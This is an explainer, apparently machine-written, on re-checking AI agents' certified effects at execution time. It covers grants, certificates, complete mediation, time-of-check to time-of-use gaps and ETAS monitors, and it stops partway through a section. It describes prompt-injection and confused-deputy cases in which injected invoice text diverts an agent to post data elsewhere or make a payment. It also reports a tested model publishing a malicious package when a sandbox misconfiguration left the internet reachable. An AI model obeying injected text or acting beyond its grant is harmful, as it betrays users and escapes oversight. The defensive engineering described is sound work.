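# Re-checking certified effects at execution time as defence in depth

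## Tasks, grants, checkers and executors

Re-checking certified effects at execution time is a computer security technique for running programs that nobody fully trusts. The system checks each program before it starts and accepts it only if the user has allowed everything it can do. The component that runs the program then checks each action against what the user has allowed, just before the action happens. If the first check was right and nothing went wrong after it, the second never refuses anything. The value of the second check therefore depends on how often the first fails and whether the second catches what the first missed.

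AI agents have made the question practical. An agent is a language model coupled to software that carries out the actions the model outputs. Many agents output one action at a time. In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026) favour having the agent write a short program that combines many actions with loops and conditions, because this reduces the text the model must process and leaves a program that people can audit. Such programs often run with little human oversight, so software has to do most of the vetting.

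### From source program to effect

An effect is an action by which a program interacts with something outside itself, such as reading a file, sending a request or making a payment. Adding two numbers is not an effect. *Don't Trust the Code, Check Its Effects* (Hu, Goel and Bindschaedler, 2026), which is about device drivers, counts only operations that change outside state, while *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) also counts reading a file. The wider definition suits agents better because a program that reads the wrong file may already have exposed a secret.

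The stages run in this order:

```
source program -> compiler -> task -> checker -> certificate -> executor -> effect
```

An agent or a person writes the source program, and a compiler translates it into a task, which is an executable program or plan. The user supplies a grant, an explicit list of the effects the task may cause, with their targets and limits. The checker examines the task before it runs and accepts it only if its possible effects fit the grant. If the checker accepts the task, it issues a certificate that records which effects the task may cause. The executor runs the task and performs its effects. In the re-check, the executor itself compares a concrete effect with the grant just before performing it.

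Suppose a user wants an agent to total a folder of invoices and send the result to the accounts department. The grant might read:

```
GRANT  invoices, version 1
  read   files under /work/invoices     at most 200
  post   to accounts.example.com        at most 1
  refuse everything else
```

After compilation, the agent's program amounts to this:

```
task total_invoices(names: list of FileName)
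    total = 0
    for name in first(200, names)
        text  = read("/work/invoices/" + name)
        total = total + amount_due(text)
    post("accounts.example.com", summary(total))
```

A `FileName` is a piece of text that contains no slash and is not the double dot that stands for the parent folder, so no name can lead the path upwards and out. The functions `amount_due` and `summary` only compute. The checker finds two instructions that cause effects. The read sits in a loop that runs at most 200 times, and its path always consists of the granted folder and a plain name. The post sits outside the loop and has a fixed host. The checker accepts the task and writes:

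```
CERTIFICATE
  task   hash of its exact bytes: 7c1e...
  grant  invoices, version 1
  read   /work/invoices/<FileName>      at most 200
  post   accounts.example.com           at most 1
  open   where links inside the folder lead
```

The hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any byte of the task changes, so nobody can attach the certificate to a different program. Working designs bind approval to code in similar ways. In L3M, an agent runtime built at Amazon (Eisenach, George and colleagues, *L3M*, 2026), a human approves a build script by its hash, so any later edit invalidates the approval. The dispatch code in *Certified Purity for Cognitive Workflow Executors* (2026) takes a compiled program with its certificate and a proof, and runs the program only if they pass verification.

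### Why systems check before the run

A checker can refuse a bad task before the task has done anything. If the agent had written two posts instead of one, an executor with no checker in front of it would perform up to 200 reads and the first post before refusing the second, leaving the accounts department with half a report. When an effect is irreversible, as a payment often is, stopping halfway can be worse than never starting. An agent can also recover easily from a refusal. In ELBA, a system that Zhou and colleagues wrote in Haskell, a program that fails the check goes back to the model with the error message, and the model tries again.

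One check also covers every path through the program. If a task posted to a second host only when the total exceeded a million, a hundred test runs on ordinary invoices would never reach that line, but a checker would still read it. Odersky and colleagues give this as a main reason for using types, which are labels that let a compiler track what each piece of code may do. They say that the guarantees types provide hold for all inputs, not just the tested ones, and add no monitoring overhead while the program runs.

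A task's author may be careless or under somebody else's influence. Prompt injection is an attack in which text that a language model reads carries instructions that divert the model from its user's purpose. The hostile text may be in the prompt itself (direct injection) or reach the model through a file, a web page or a tool's output (indirect injection). An agent that opened one of the invoices while writing its program might find a line telling it to copy the figures to another host, and might obey. The checker does not need to detect the deception, only a post that the grant does not list. Eisenach and colleagues design for this case by assuming that the injection succeeds and the model does whatever the text says, and then asking what the grant still lets the model do.

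### What only the run reveals

A checker works from a description of what a task will do, but the effects occur in a particular run. Hu and colleagues argue against relying on proofs alone because of this difference.

One limit of the checker is that it runs before the file names are available, since `total_invoices` receives them only when it starts. The checker can show that any `FileName` keeps the path's text inside the folder, but if the grant covered only forty invoices that the user had ticked, reading the code could not settle whether a given file was one of them. *ETAS* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a programming language for agent systems, leaves such conditions to the host that performs the effects. The host checks the concrete arguments and what has happened so far, for instance whether a person consented to this particular change to a file.

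Files can also change after the checker has finished. A symbolic link is a folder entry that points to a file somewhere else. If somebody makes `march.txt` in the invoice folder a link to the system's password file, the path's text still satisfies the grant, even though the file it leads to is outside it. L3M therefore uses a proved rule to keep the text of a path inside the agent's folders, and the code that opens files refuses links at run time. ELBA follows links during the run and rejects a result outside the permitted folder.

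A system can validate something that then changes, and act on the stale result. Security engineers call this problem time-of-check to time-of-use. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, studied it in agents that validate a file or a service's reply, which someone then modifies before the agent uses it. The survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) covers follow-on work on ten open-source browser agents, where a web page can change between the agent's plan and its click.

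The grant itself may lapse. In *Lingering Authority*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) tested PORTICO, a monitor that gives a coding agent temporary access to a file and withdraws it once the subgoal that needed the file is complete. PORTICO rejected all ten attempts to reuse access after its withdrawal, while a comparison system with the same grants but no withdrawal permitted all ten. PORTICO's test setup handled requests one at a time. In a system that handles several at once, an effect that has already been approved can still go through after the withdrawal, unless the system puts requests and withdrawals into a consistent order or validates the access again immediately before the effect.

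### Open checks and repeated checks

A check during the run can thus do either of two jobs. An open check decides something that the checker could not decide. A repeated check decides again something that the certificate already records. The invoice task needs both if its executor is to re-check everything:

| Condition | Before the run | During the run |
|---|---|---|
| At most 200 reads | The loop's limit settles it | Repeated |
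| One post, to accounts.example.com | The code has one post and a fixed host | Repeated |
| The path's text stays under /work/invoices | The type `FileName` settles it | Repeated |
| The file behind the path is under /work/invoices | The checker cannot know | Open |
| The user has not withdrawn the grant | The checker cannot know | Open |

Re-checking certified effects at execution time is a repeated check. Omitting an open check leaves a hole in the system from the day it ships, but omitting a repeated check leaves none as long as the compiler, the checker and the executor all work as intended. The case for re-checking rests on three faults that upset this assumption: compiler bugs, malformed tasks and malicious inputs.

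ETAS does both jobs with one mechanism. For example, a rule might require a request for human approval before any request to apply a patch. The compiler turns the rule into a finite-state machine, which reads requests in order and enters a rejecting state when one breaks the rule. It then computes the set *U* of states the machine could end up in, across every sequence of requests the program might make. If *U* contains no rejecting states, the compiler has proved that the program obeys the rule. If *U* contains only rejecting states, the compiler refuses the program. If *U* contains both kinds of state, because, say, one branch asks for approval first and another applies the patch first, the compiler accepts the program and keeps the machine as a monitor for the run, which is an open check. The language's formal definition sends each request through the same machine even where the proof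 succeeded, and there the check repeats what the compiler has already proved.

A single line of code can also serve both purposes. The component of L3M that calls the operating system repeats the earlier check that each call is within its permitted scope, and the same step adds a new check that refuses symbolic links.

This makes evidence about run-time checks easy to misread. PORTICO's ten rejections are a good argument for checking during the run, but they give little support for repeating an earlier check, because no earlier check could have determined when the access would end. A blocked effect supports repeating a check only if the checker had already ruled that effect out, or should have.

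Neither kind of check tests whether the task does its job correctly. A task can send a wrong total to a permitted host without exceeding its grant. Hu and colleagues illustrate the difference between permission and correctness with a disk driver that must write to block 100 but proposes block 200. The block is legal and the data come from an authorised buffer, so the permission check passes. Only a component that holds the original request can detect the error. They propose such a component in a position paper, without an implementation.

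### The reference monitor and complete mediation

The idea of validating every action as it happens is half a century old. In 1972 the United States Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, including people who might write hostile programs for it. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported a panel's solution, the reference monitor. This is the principle that a system validates "all references by any program to any program, data or device" against a list of authorised kinds of reference. The hardware and software that implement this principle must be tamper-proof, check every reference, and be small enough to analyse and test completely.

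Anderson assessed a Honeywell computer against these requirements. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own memory, but lifted this restriction while most of the operating system ran on the user's behalf, so it was not always in force. The operating system could not serve as the monitor either, because at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was far too large to analyse. Anderson also asked that compilers either be certifiably free of trapdoors or produce output that others can verify independently. A checker that examines the compiled task instead of the source takes the second approach.

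Three years later, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* listed the requirement that every reference invoke the monitor among eight design principles, under the name still used for it, complete mediation. It requires a system to check every access to every object for authority. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that proposals to save time by remembering the result of an authority check should be "examined skeptically", since a change in authority makes the remembered result wrong. The same caution applies to a certificate, which is a remembered result of this kind.

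For an executor, complete mediation means that every effect must pass through the re-check, so one unguarded route defeats it. In *Sovereign Assurance Boundary*, He and Yu (2026) argue that an agent cannot change infrastructure without a valid certificate, and their first assumption is that the infrastructure accepts changes only from the broker that verifies certificates. L3M can grant an agent an unrestricted command line, which Eisenach and colleagues exclude from their confinement argument. Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, counted complete mediation among the principles that "have failed to thrive", while least privilege, the rule of giving each program only the access it needs, became standard.

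Every such guarantee, like any proof about a checker, also has a trusted base, meaning all the components that must work correctly for it to hold. L3M's trusted base includes the Lean language's compiler and core proof checker, six small C files, the Linux kernel and several utility programs.

Defence in depth means layering several protections so that security does not depend on any one of them. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, describes it as a strategy that combines people, technology and operations to set up barriers across multiple layers of an organisation. The industrial standard reproduced in IADC Lexicon's *Defense in Depth* is closer to the case of a checker and an executor, because it applies the idea even to single systems and notes that other layers can mitigate a flaw in one layer. *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (2026) applies the same reasoning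 to agents, where execution-time defences are meant to limit harm from code that gets past validation.

A second layer helps only to the extent that it fails on different cases from the first. A shared fault is one mistake that makes both the checker and the re-check fail on the same case. If both use the same routine to read grants, and that routine treats `/work/invoices` as also covering `/work/invoices-private`, the re-check repeats the checker's error. ETAS has this weakness where its proof and its monitor rely on the same finite-state machine, since a bug in building the machine would cause errors in both. A second layer can also be too strict. If the executor miscounts and stops the invoice task at its 199th read, that is a false denial, the refusal of an effect that the grant allows.

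## How the executor re-checks an effect, and the three faults it is meant to catch

With its certificate issued, the invoice task is ready to run. The re-check begins when the executor loads the task and continues at every effect the task requests. Suppose that the user's grant also expires at 18:00. In outline, the executor's code is then:

```
load(task_bytes, certificate):
    require signature_is_valid(certificate)
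    require hash(task_bytes) == certificate.task_hash
    grant = grant_store.fetch(certificate.grant_id)
    run(task_bytes, grant)

perform(operation, arguments, grant):
    atomically:
        request = canonical_form(operation, arguments)
        entry   = grant.entry_for(request.operation, request.target)
        require entry exists
        require entry.used < entry.limit
        require current_time < grant.expiry
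        require grant is not revoked
        entry.used = entry.used + 1
        record(request, "started")
        result = carry_out(request)
        record(request, result)
    return result

on any failed requirement or error:
    record the refusal and stop the task
```

The task can produce an effect only by calling the function `perform`. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) specifies most of the function's steps for high-risk agent actions such as money transfers.

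### Binding the certificate to the task

The executor hashes the bytes it is about to run and compares the result with the hash in the certificate. A match shows that the certificate describes these bytes, but not who wrote it, because anyone can hash their own task and put the hash in a certificate. The checker therefore signs each certificate with a private key, and the executor verifies the signature before relying on anything in the certificate.

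*Certified Purity for Cognitive Workflow Executors* describes a detailed gate of this kind. Its tasks are modules in WebAssembly, a portable bytecode format in which a program must list every outside function it can call. These functions are the module's imports. The design permits only imports that compute something or that add a description of a desired effect to an output list. After the task returns, an interpreter goes through the list, checks permissions and performs the effects. The certificate holds a hash of the module, a hash of a "purity proof" (the imports, each classified as permitted or not) and a signature over both hashes. The gate makes six checks before a run and stops at the first failure:

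1. The signature is valid for this module and this proof.
2. The module's hash matches the certificate.
3. The proof's hash matches the certificate.
4. The imports in the proof match those that the gate reads from the module itself.
5. Every import is on the current list of permitted functions.
6. The proof concludes that the module is pure, meaning that it cannot perform effects itself.

Checks 4 and 5 repeat the certifier's work on the module's bytes, so a wrong proof does not pass merely because its signature is valid. They work regardless of which compiler produced the module. On four implemented modules, verification took 39 to 42 microseconds. The gate establishes only that a module has to request its effects through the interpreter, which must still check whether each request is permitted.

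A loader can also repeat the checker's whole analysis. Metere (2026), in *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills*, proposes this for skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a particular kind of job. The producer ships each skill with evidence that it stays within the capabilities it declares. When the user's system starts up, it goes through five steps:

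1. Verify the skill's signature.
2. Confirm that the signer may vouch for skills at the highest trust level.
3. Analyse the scripts again and compare their possible effects with the declared capabilities.
4. Type-check again the function through which all tool calls pass.
5. Repeat a search for short sequences of calls that would break the rules.

The system treats the producer's results only as a cache to compare with its own results. A difference in step 3 blocks admission. In Metere's worked example, the analysis finds a script that writes to a cache folder, although the skill declares only a download and a read.

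This protocol guards against a dishonest producer. It does much less about a mistake in the analyser, because the same analyser will repeat the mistake when it reads the same scripts again. The protocol also runs before the task, so it has no concrete file names to work with. Comparing each effect with the grant avoids both limits because it checks actual requests and doesn't analyse code.

The executor fetches the grant from its own store. If it accepted a copy that arrived with the task, whoever built the task could write the grant too.

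### Comparing one effect with the grant

When the task asks to read a file, `perform` puts the request into canonical form, which is one standard spelling for all requests that mean the same thing. The paths `/work/invoices/march.txt` and `/work/invoices/./march.txt` lead to the same file, and capital letters make no difference in host names, so comparing the raw text would treat equivalent requests as different. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) lists parsing, normalising paths and translating host names into network addresses as part of enforcement.

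A forbidden request can pass as a permitted one if both get the same canonical form, and a valid request can be wrongly denied if it gets a different form from an equivalent one. *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents* (Shu, 2026) reports that an early version of its mechanism had the second problem. It refused valid requests because it compared an internal identifier that another component could regenerate without changing the underlying permission.

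Wu and colleagues also require the request to be complete. Every value that affects the outcome must be fixed before the check, so a task cannot get approval to post "to the usual address" and choose the address afterwards. For the same reason, `perform` carries out the `request` object it has just checked and never returns to the original arguments. The security argument of *AID-Guard* (2026), a system for authorising agents' effects, likewise assumes that the system sends exactly the request it approved.

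The executor then looks for a grant entry with the same operation and a target that covers the requested one. For the 41st invoice, it finds the entry for reads, confirms that the task has used 40 of its 200 reads, and then checks the expiry time and revocation. *AID-Guard* assumes a trusted clock that fails closed, so the system refuses the effect if it can't establish the time.

Koch (2026), in *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition*, gives a similar list for larger effects, such as deploying software, writing firmware to a device or sending a circuit board for manufacture. Immediately before the effect, the system should re-check these items atomically:

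- the hash of the thing about to take effect
- the hash of the policy that applies
- the approver's authority, and whether anyone has revoked it
- the single-use approval, which the effect uses up
- the scope of the action and of the resources it touches
- the dispatch guard, a last condition on sending the action.

The policy hash prevents a system from approving an action under one version of the rules and executing it under another. The invoice certificate therefore names version 1 of the grant. If the user narrows the grant to version 2, the old certificate no longer applies and the checker must examine the task again. Wu and colleagues require this even when the new policy would still permit the action. Koch's reference code applies such rules to test cases, but Koch has not shown them working in live coding agents or in production.

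The executor writes one record before the effect and another after it. *Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026) requires the system to seal the record before the effect becomes permanent, so a crash may leave a record without an effect but should not leave an effect without a record. The second record is needed because a request can time out without showing whether it took effect. In the outline, `perform` counts the post as used before sending it, so the task cannot post again after a timeout, even if the accounts department received nothing. This risks a false denial to avoid sending the summary twice.

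The executor refuses an action on any error, including when the grant store does not respond or a path does not parse. Rhodes and Kang also require that nothing that follows from a refused action has an effect. The outline meets this requirement by stopping the task.

### Why the check and the effect must be one step

Suppose `perform` made every comparison but released its lock before carrying out the request. Two copies of the invoice task run under the same grant, which permits one post. The executor checks the counter for the first copy and finds the post unused. It checks for the second copy before the counter has been updated, and finds the same. Both copies then post, so the accounts department gets two summaries even though each check was correct when the executor made it.

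Fernandez (2026), in *Atomic Decision Boundaries*, states the problem in general form. Let Adm(*s*, *a*) be true when action *a* is permissible in state *s*. A system that decides and acts in separate steps can go through this sequence:

```
s --decide(a)--> s --e--> s* --execute(a)--> s'

Adm(s, a) is true        Adm(s*, a) is false
```

Here *e* is an event outside the system's control, such as another process locking the file that *a* is about to write. The system acts in state *s\** on a decision it made in state *s*. A better policy would not help, since the policy gave the right answer for *s*. Deciding again just before acting would not solve the problem either, because *e* can still occur between the new decision and the action. The system has to prevent *e* from occurring between them, for instance by holding a lock across both steps or putting both in one database transaction.

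The proof is short because it assumes that *e* can happen at any moment and can make the action impermissible. Fernandez notes that there is no gap to exploit where nothing else can change the relevant state. Among the invoice task's conditions, the argument therefore applies to the counter, the revocation status and the file behind a path, but not to the request's operation and host, which cannot change once the executor has built the request.

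The executor can open a file, find out where the opened file really is, and then read it through the same handle, so swapping a link afterwards makes no difference. The executor has no such control over a remote service. *AID-Guard* therefore assumes that the service itself enforces any condition on state that might change, such as paying an invoice only if it is still unpaid.

Wu and colleagues state that a re-check followed by a separate effect does not conform to their specification if anything can happen in between. They tested their implementation in 100 trials, each with 32 simultaneous attempts to use a single-use permission. In every trial, exactly one attempt succeeded and caused exactly one effect. The permissions were all in one program's memory, where atomicity is much easier to achieve than across several machines.

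Shu measured what weaker checks miss. The experiment took 10,302 actions that agents had proposed in AgentDojo, a test suite for prompt injection, and simulated changes between approval and execution. After these changes 4,403 of the actions were no longer valid:

| What the system checks | Invalid actions it lets through |
|---|---|
| Everything, but only at approval | 100% |
| At execution, only that the action is the approved one | 60.5% |
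| At execution, only that the authorisation still holds | 39.0% |
| At execution, both | 0% |

The 100% follows from the experiment's design, since a finished check cannot detect later changes. The two middle rows are more informative because each describes an executor that re-checks but leaves something out. All four versions let through all 5,899 valid actions. On a broader suite of 2,560 attacks, the full version still let through a quarter of the invalid effects, because some attacks broke conditions it did not represent. Like PORTICO's ten rejections, the AgentDojo results are better evidence for checking late than for checking twice, because every simulated change came after approval.

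Little research addresses this gap in agents. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* lists only two papers on it. In one, Lilienthal and Hong combined three defences, including one that fuses tools, and reduced the share of vulnerable runs only from 12% to 8%.

### Compiler bugs

A compiler bug can get past the checker only if the checker does not examine the compiler's output. The checker in the invoice example examines the compiled task, including any mistakes the compiler made. Other systems check the source program, as Odersky and colleagues do with types. Some executors also compile a task again after the check, usually into machine code.

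Suppose a program's source contains a debugging line that posts each invoice's text to `debug.example.com` under a condition that is always false. The checker reads the source, works out that this line never runs, and accepts the program. The compiler should then remove the line, but a bug makes it remove only the condition. The build system hashes the emitted bytes for the certificate, so the signature is valid and the hash matches when the executor loads the task.

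The task reads the first invoice and tries to post it to `debug.example.com`. The executor checks the operation and host against the grant, finds no entry that covers them, and refuses at the matching step. By then the task has read one file and sent nothing.

If the bug moves the permitted post inside the loop, the re-check reduces the damage but does not prevent it. The executor allows the first post, which now contains the total of a single invoice, and refuses the second because the task has used up its limit. If the bug instead makes the task add up the amounts wrongly, every effect fits the grant and the executor refuses nothing.

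The gate in *Certified Purity for Cognitive Workflow Executors* reads the imports from the compiled module, so it would catch a bug that added a forbidden import. It would miss a wrong host in a call to a permitted import, which the interpreter's permission check is meant to catch by examining each request.

### Malformed tasks

A malformed task is one that reaches the executor in a form the checker never accepted. Somebody may have written it by hand in the executor's own format and submitted it directly, bypassing the checker. The executor finds either no certificate or one with an invalid signature, and refuses to load the task.

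A task may also change after the check, through tampering, a damaged disk or a tool that rewrites programs to make them faster. Suppose the loop's limit was 200 when the task was checked and later becomes 2,000. The hash of the task's bytes then differs from the one in the certificate, so the executor again refuses to load them.

Finally, a deployment script may pair the task with last month's certificate. The checker accepted both versions of the program and both certificates are genuine, but the hash shows that this certificate belongs to the earlier version. Koch lists valid evidence attached to the wrong artefact among the cases that any test of such a system should cover.

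All these refusals happen before the first effect, so no task stops half-way. The comparison at each effect is a backup in case the loading checks fail, perhaps because somebody has stolen the signing key or a developer has switched off the hash comparison and forgotten about it. The altered task would then run, but the executor would refuse its 201st read. A thief with the signing key could still write a certificate that names a broader grant from the store, so the executor should also confirm that the grant belongs to this user and this run.

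### Malicious inputs

Here the task and its certificate are both in order, and the trouble arrives in the data. Suppose that an invoice can name a supporting file and that the task reads this file as well:

```
extra = to_file_name(field(text, "attachment"))
more  = read("/work/invoices/" + extra)
```

In the checker's analysis, the path is always the granted folder followed by a `FileName`. The checker relies on `to_file_name` to reject anything that is not a plain name. Suppose a bug makes this function accept a value that leads out of the folder, and a hostile supplier puts such a value in an invoice. The executor reduces the concrete path to canonical form, finds that it lies outside `/work/invoices`, and refuses the effect at the matching step.

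The type `FileName` should already have ruled the path out, so this check is a repeat. It works only if the executor computes the canonical form with different code. If `canonical_form` called `to_file_name`, any path that wrongly passed the first check would also pass the second.

A malicious input can also do harm without any bug in the code. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a user who authorises an agent to summarise invoices from an inbox. One message contains text that asks for a payment. The agent hands the request to a finance agent but does not pass on the read-only restriction. The payment tool receives a valid credential and pays. Security engineers call this a confused deputy, meaning a program that misuses its own legitimate authority on behalf of somebody who has none. A re-check against the user's grant would refuse the payment,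 but only if the component making the check received the restriction that the first agent dropped.

The executor does not need to identify what went wrong in any of these cases. The formal model in *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* relies on this property. One layer of the model tries to interpret the agent's intent, and another examines the parameters of the actual effect, however the agent arrived at it. The paper proves its guarantee only for the second layer.

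### Where to put the re-check

The outline places `perform` in the interpreter, the part of the executor that carries out the task's instructions. Designers can also put the re-check at the tool boundary, in a wrapper or gateway around each tool the task calls. Or they can put it in the operating system, which handles every program's requests to open files and network connections.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* compares six placements for a check and finds a recurring trade-off. Moving the check from the language model towards the resource makes its decision easier to enforce and harder to evade, but the check then has less information about the job and what the effect is for.

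*Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, 2026) compares the information available to a guard at the tool boundary with that available to a sandbox, a restricted environment enforced from below. When an agent reads a file, the guard receives the path the agent asked for, while the sandbox receives the path after the system has resolved it. When an agent posts data, the guard receives the service's name and the content, while the sandbox receives only a network connection. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management(AARM)* (2026) makes a similar point about the kernel, the core of the operating system, which handles calls such as `open`, `connect` and `write` but has no representation of sending an email. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) attributes this to layering, since a lower layer has no access to the meaning of what a higher layer does. One post by the invoice task may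 involve many writes, and several posts may share a connection, so a limit of one post would be hard to enforce in the kernel.

Checks at the tool boundary miss what happens inside a tool. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a script that an agent wrote earlier, which commits code when it runs. A wrapper detects the request to run the script but not the commit. The paper's system enforces rules in the kernel for every process the agent starts, which adds between 1.9% and 8.4% to running time.

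Applied to the invoice task, the three placements compare as follows:

| Case | Interpreter | Tool boundary | Operating system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler bug adds a post to another host | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses if the host has a different address |
| Compiler bug adds a second post to the granted host | Refuses | Refuses if it keeps count | Usually cannot tell |
| Compiler bug yields machine code that calls the operating system directly | Misses it | Misses it | Refuses effects outside its rules |
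| Somebody alters the task after the check | Refuses to load it | Refuses only effects outside the grant | Refuses only effects outside its rules |
| An input leads a read out of the folder | Refuses | Refuses if it resolves the path correctly | Refuses |
| A permitted tool starts another program | Misses that program's effects | Misses that program's effects | Refuses effects outside its rules |

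For ordinary faults, the interpreter is the best single place for the re-check because it has the task's bytes, the full request and the counters. The operating system is most useful for faults that bypass the interpreter. *AgentKernel* (2026) combines the two levels. It evaluates a request at the tool level, where it can take into account the agent's intent and the source of its inputs, then turns the decision into a list of permitted system calls and installs the list in the kernel before the tool starts. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* also recommends kernel checks as a backstop to checks that have more context. For the invoice task, the interpreter could count reads and posts while the operating system confined the whole process to one folder and one network address.

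### What the re-check cannot catch

An effect can match the grant exactly and still do harm. Singh and Srinivasa studied a coding agent that had to upload a status report to an approved service. When hostile text led the agent to include a secret in the upload, a rule that checked only the destination allowed it. The grant can also limit content, but this brings back the problem of canonical form. In a very small follow-up, a rule that required the exact expected content blocked the attacks but also refused harmless uploads that were formatted differently. A version that normalised the formatting before checking the content accepted the harmless uploads and still blocked the attacks.

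An agent can cause harm without producing any effect that a grant would list. Metere points out that an agent can reveal sensitive information in an ordinary message to its user, without using any of the capabilities the system controls.

The grant may also be too broad. If the user had granted all of `/work`, the checker and the executor would both accept a read of the payroll folder inside it. Koch excludes incorrect requirements from what the re-check can address, and Rhodes and Kang say that their system confines a misled agent to its contract but does not prevent anyone from misleading it. If the checker found that the task reads only invoices, the executor could also hold the task to its certificate and refuse a read of the payroll folder caused by a compiler bug or a bad input. This would not help if the agent had written the task to read the payroll folder, because the certificate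 would then list that folder.

Effects that never reach `perform` are not re-checked. *Governed MCP* (2026), which describes a kernel-level gateway for agents' tool calls, shows how hard it is to find every route. Its author had claimed that all 123 paths from agents to the system passed through a check, but withdrew the claim after a later count found 59 paths, 43 of which were checked. Rhodes and Kang reduce the problem by giving only one component the credentials to change anything, so a request by another route lacks the credentials it needs. This works for services that require credentials, but it does not stop a program from opening a local file that its process can already read.

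A compromised executor can skip the re-check or falsify its result. *Certified Purity for Cognitive Workflow Executors* names five components in its trusted base: the WebAssembly runtime, the permitted functions, the list of those functions, the gate and the interpreter. A check in the operating system would still restrict a compromised executor, as long as the kernel was sound. Zheng and colleagues exclude a compromised kernel from their guarantees.

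## Formal results: what a proof guarantees and what it assumes

Suppose somebody has proved the checker sound, meaning that no task it accepts can cause an effect outside its certificate. The certificate for `total_invoices` fits the grant, so when the executor compares the task's effects (up to 200 reads and one post) with the grant, it will refuse none of them. The re-check therefore looks redundant.

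The argument is valid, but a proof describes tasks and executors in mathematics. It applies to a real computer only under assumptions, and three of them matter here:

- The compiler is correct. Any translation after the check has to preserve the effects that the checker found.
- The task that runs is the task that the checker examined.
- The model matches the machine. What the proof assumes about an instruction such as `read` has to agree with what the operating system and the hardware do.

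The re-check is redundant only while the proof's assumptions hold. If the executor blocks an effect that the certificate rules out, either an assumption has failed or the re-check has a bug. The proof also has to cover the checker that runs, and even checkers that were proved correct have wrongly accepted programs.

Tan and colleagues cite a 2026 case in which the real environment differed from the assumed one. Anthropic was testing its model Claude Mythos 5 on computer security tasks. The model's instructions described an offline simulation, but a configuration error had left the internet reachable. The model published a malicious package to the public Python package index, where it affected outside users. No analysis of the model's program would have found the error, because it was in the machine's network settings.

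### How ETAS proves a rule and then monitors it

ETAS gives each function an effect row and a request summary. The effect row is an unordered list of the operations that may pass from the function to its caller. The request summary describes every sequence of operations that the function might request.

The row and the summary differ when a programmer uses a handler, which is code that intercepts an operation and supplies a substitute. In a dry run, for example, a handler intercepts each request to apply a patch and leaves the files unchanged. The operation disappears from the row because it never reaches the host, but it stays in the summary. Suppose a reviewing agent may only read, and somebody adds a dry-run write to its code. The agent's row does not change, but the compiler can still reject the program because the summary contains a request that the agent may not make.

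Take again the rule that a request for approval (*g*) must come before any request to apply a patch (*w*). The rule permits the empty sequence, and any sequence of *g* and *w* that begins with *g*. Its finite-state machine has three states:

| State | After *g* | After *w* |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Asked | Rejected |
| Asked | Asked | Asked |
| Rejected | Rejected | Rejected |

The states in which a program's possible sequences end decide whether the compiler proves the rule, refuses the program or keeps a monitor:

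| Program | Possible sequences | End states | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks, then applies the patch if the answer is yes | *g*, *gw* | Asked | Proved |
| Applies the patch, then asks | *wg* | Rejected | Refused by the compiler |
| Asks first in one branch and applies first in another | *gw*, *wg* | Asked, Rejected | Accepted with a monitor |

In symbols, let L(A) be the set of sequences in the summary and L(P) the set that the rule permits. The compiler has proved the rule when

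```
Pref(L(A)) ⊆ L(P)
```

where Pref adds every initial part of each sequence, since a program may stop or fail halfway.

The machine records only that the program asked, so the rule permits a patch even after the answer "no", and any number of patches after a single question. In the example, the program's own `if` tests the answer. The host checks whether anyone consented to this particular patch.

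At run time, each request goes through these steps:

1. Every active monitor advances by one request, even where the compiler has proved the rule. If one of them enters its rejecting state, the program halts.
2. If a handler covers the operation, the handler supplies the result and the host does nothing.
3. Otherwise the host requires that the operation is in the declared effect row, and that a grant covers its concrete arguments in the light of what has happened so far.
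4. The host performs the operation.

### What the ETAS theorems cover

Tan and colleagues prove their theorems for a small core version of the language. They assume that every effect passes through the host's checks, and that no host operation has effects it does not report. Let *t* be the record of a run, A the program's request summary and ε its effect row. Their theorem on effects is then

```
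requests(t) ∈ Pref(L(A))        effects(t) ⊆ ε
```

so a program never asks for a sequence outside its summary, and never causes an effect outside its row. Other theorems establish that a well-typed program does not get stuck, that its requests always obey the rule, and that a handler can neither hide a request nor bypass the host's checks.

One theorem gives conditions under which the monitor is dead code. If the compiler has proved the rule and the later stages preserve the summary, removing the monitor changes no successful run and allows no violations. The row check and the grant stay in place.

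The proof assumes that the compiler stages after the check are correct. In ETAS, an optimiser that rewrites the program after the check to make it faster could violate this assumption. Tan and colleagues compared optimised and unoptimised versions of 26 synthetic workflows and found that both versions of each workflow gave the same results and effect summaries. This is good evidence for those workflows, but it does not prove that the assumption holds for other programs.

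The tests of the safety checks were smaller. The compiler accepted two valid programs and rejected four with deliberate errors, such as a missing approval. Tan and colleagues also wrote a coding agent in ETAS and ran its file-reading component through ten scripted scenarios, of which four finished normally and six stopped where they should. They tested the construction of monitors in a separate Python model, which agreed with a direct reading of the rules in all 419,712 comparisons, covering 384 rules and every sequence of up to six requests. They list handlers, host services and grants in the working prototype but no run-time monitor, so none of their experiments measures how often a monitor refuses a request after a successful proof.

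ETAS also offers "harness rechecking", in which the compiler verifies edited agent code against the old rules before the code runs. This is not a re-check in the sense used here, which happens at execution time.

### Which ETAS layer is independent

The monitor, the row check and the grant protect against different mistakes. Suppose the compiler's analysis misses a write inside a helper function, so that its proof is wrong. The monitor reads the requests the program actually makes, so it still refuses a write that comes before any request for approval. It would also refuse the write if an optimiser had moved it ahead of the request.

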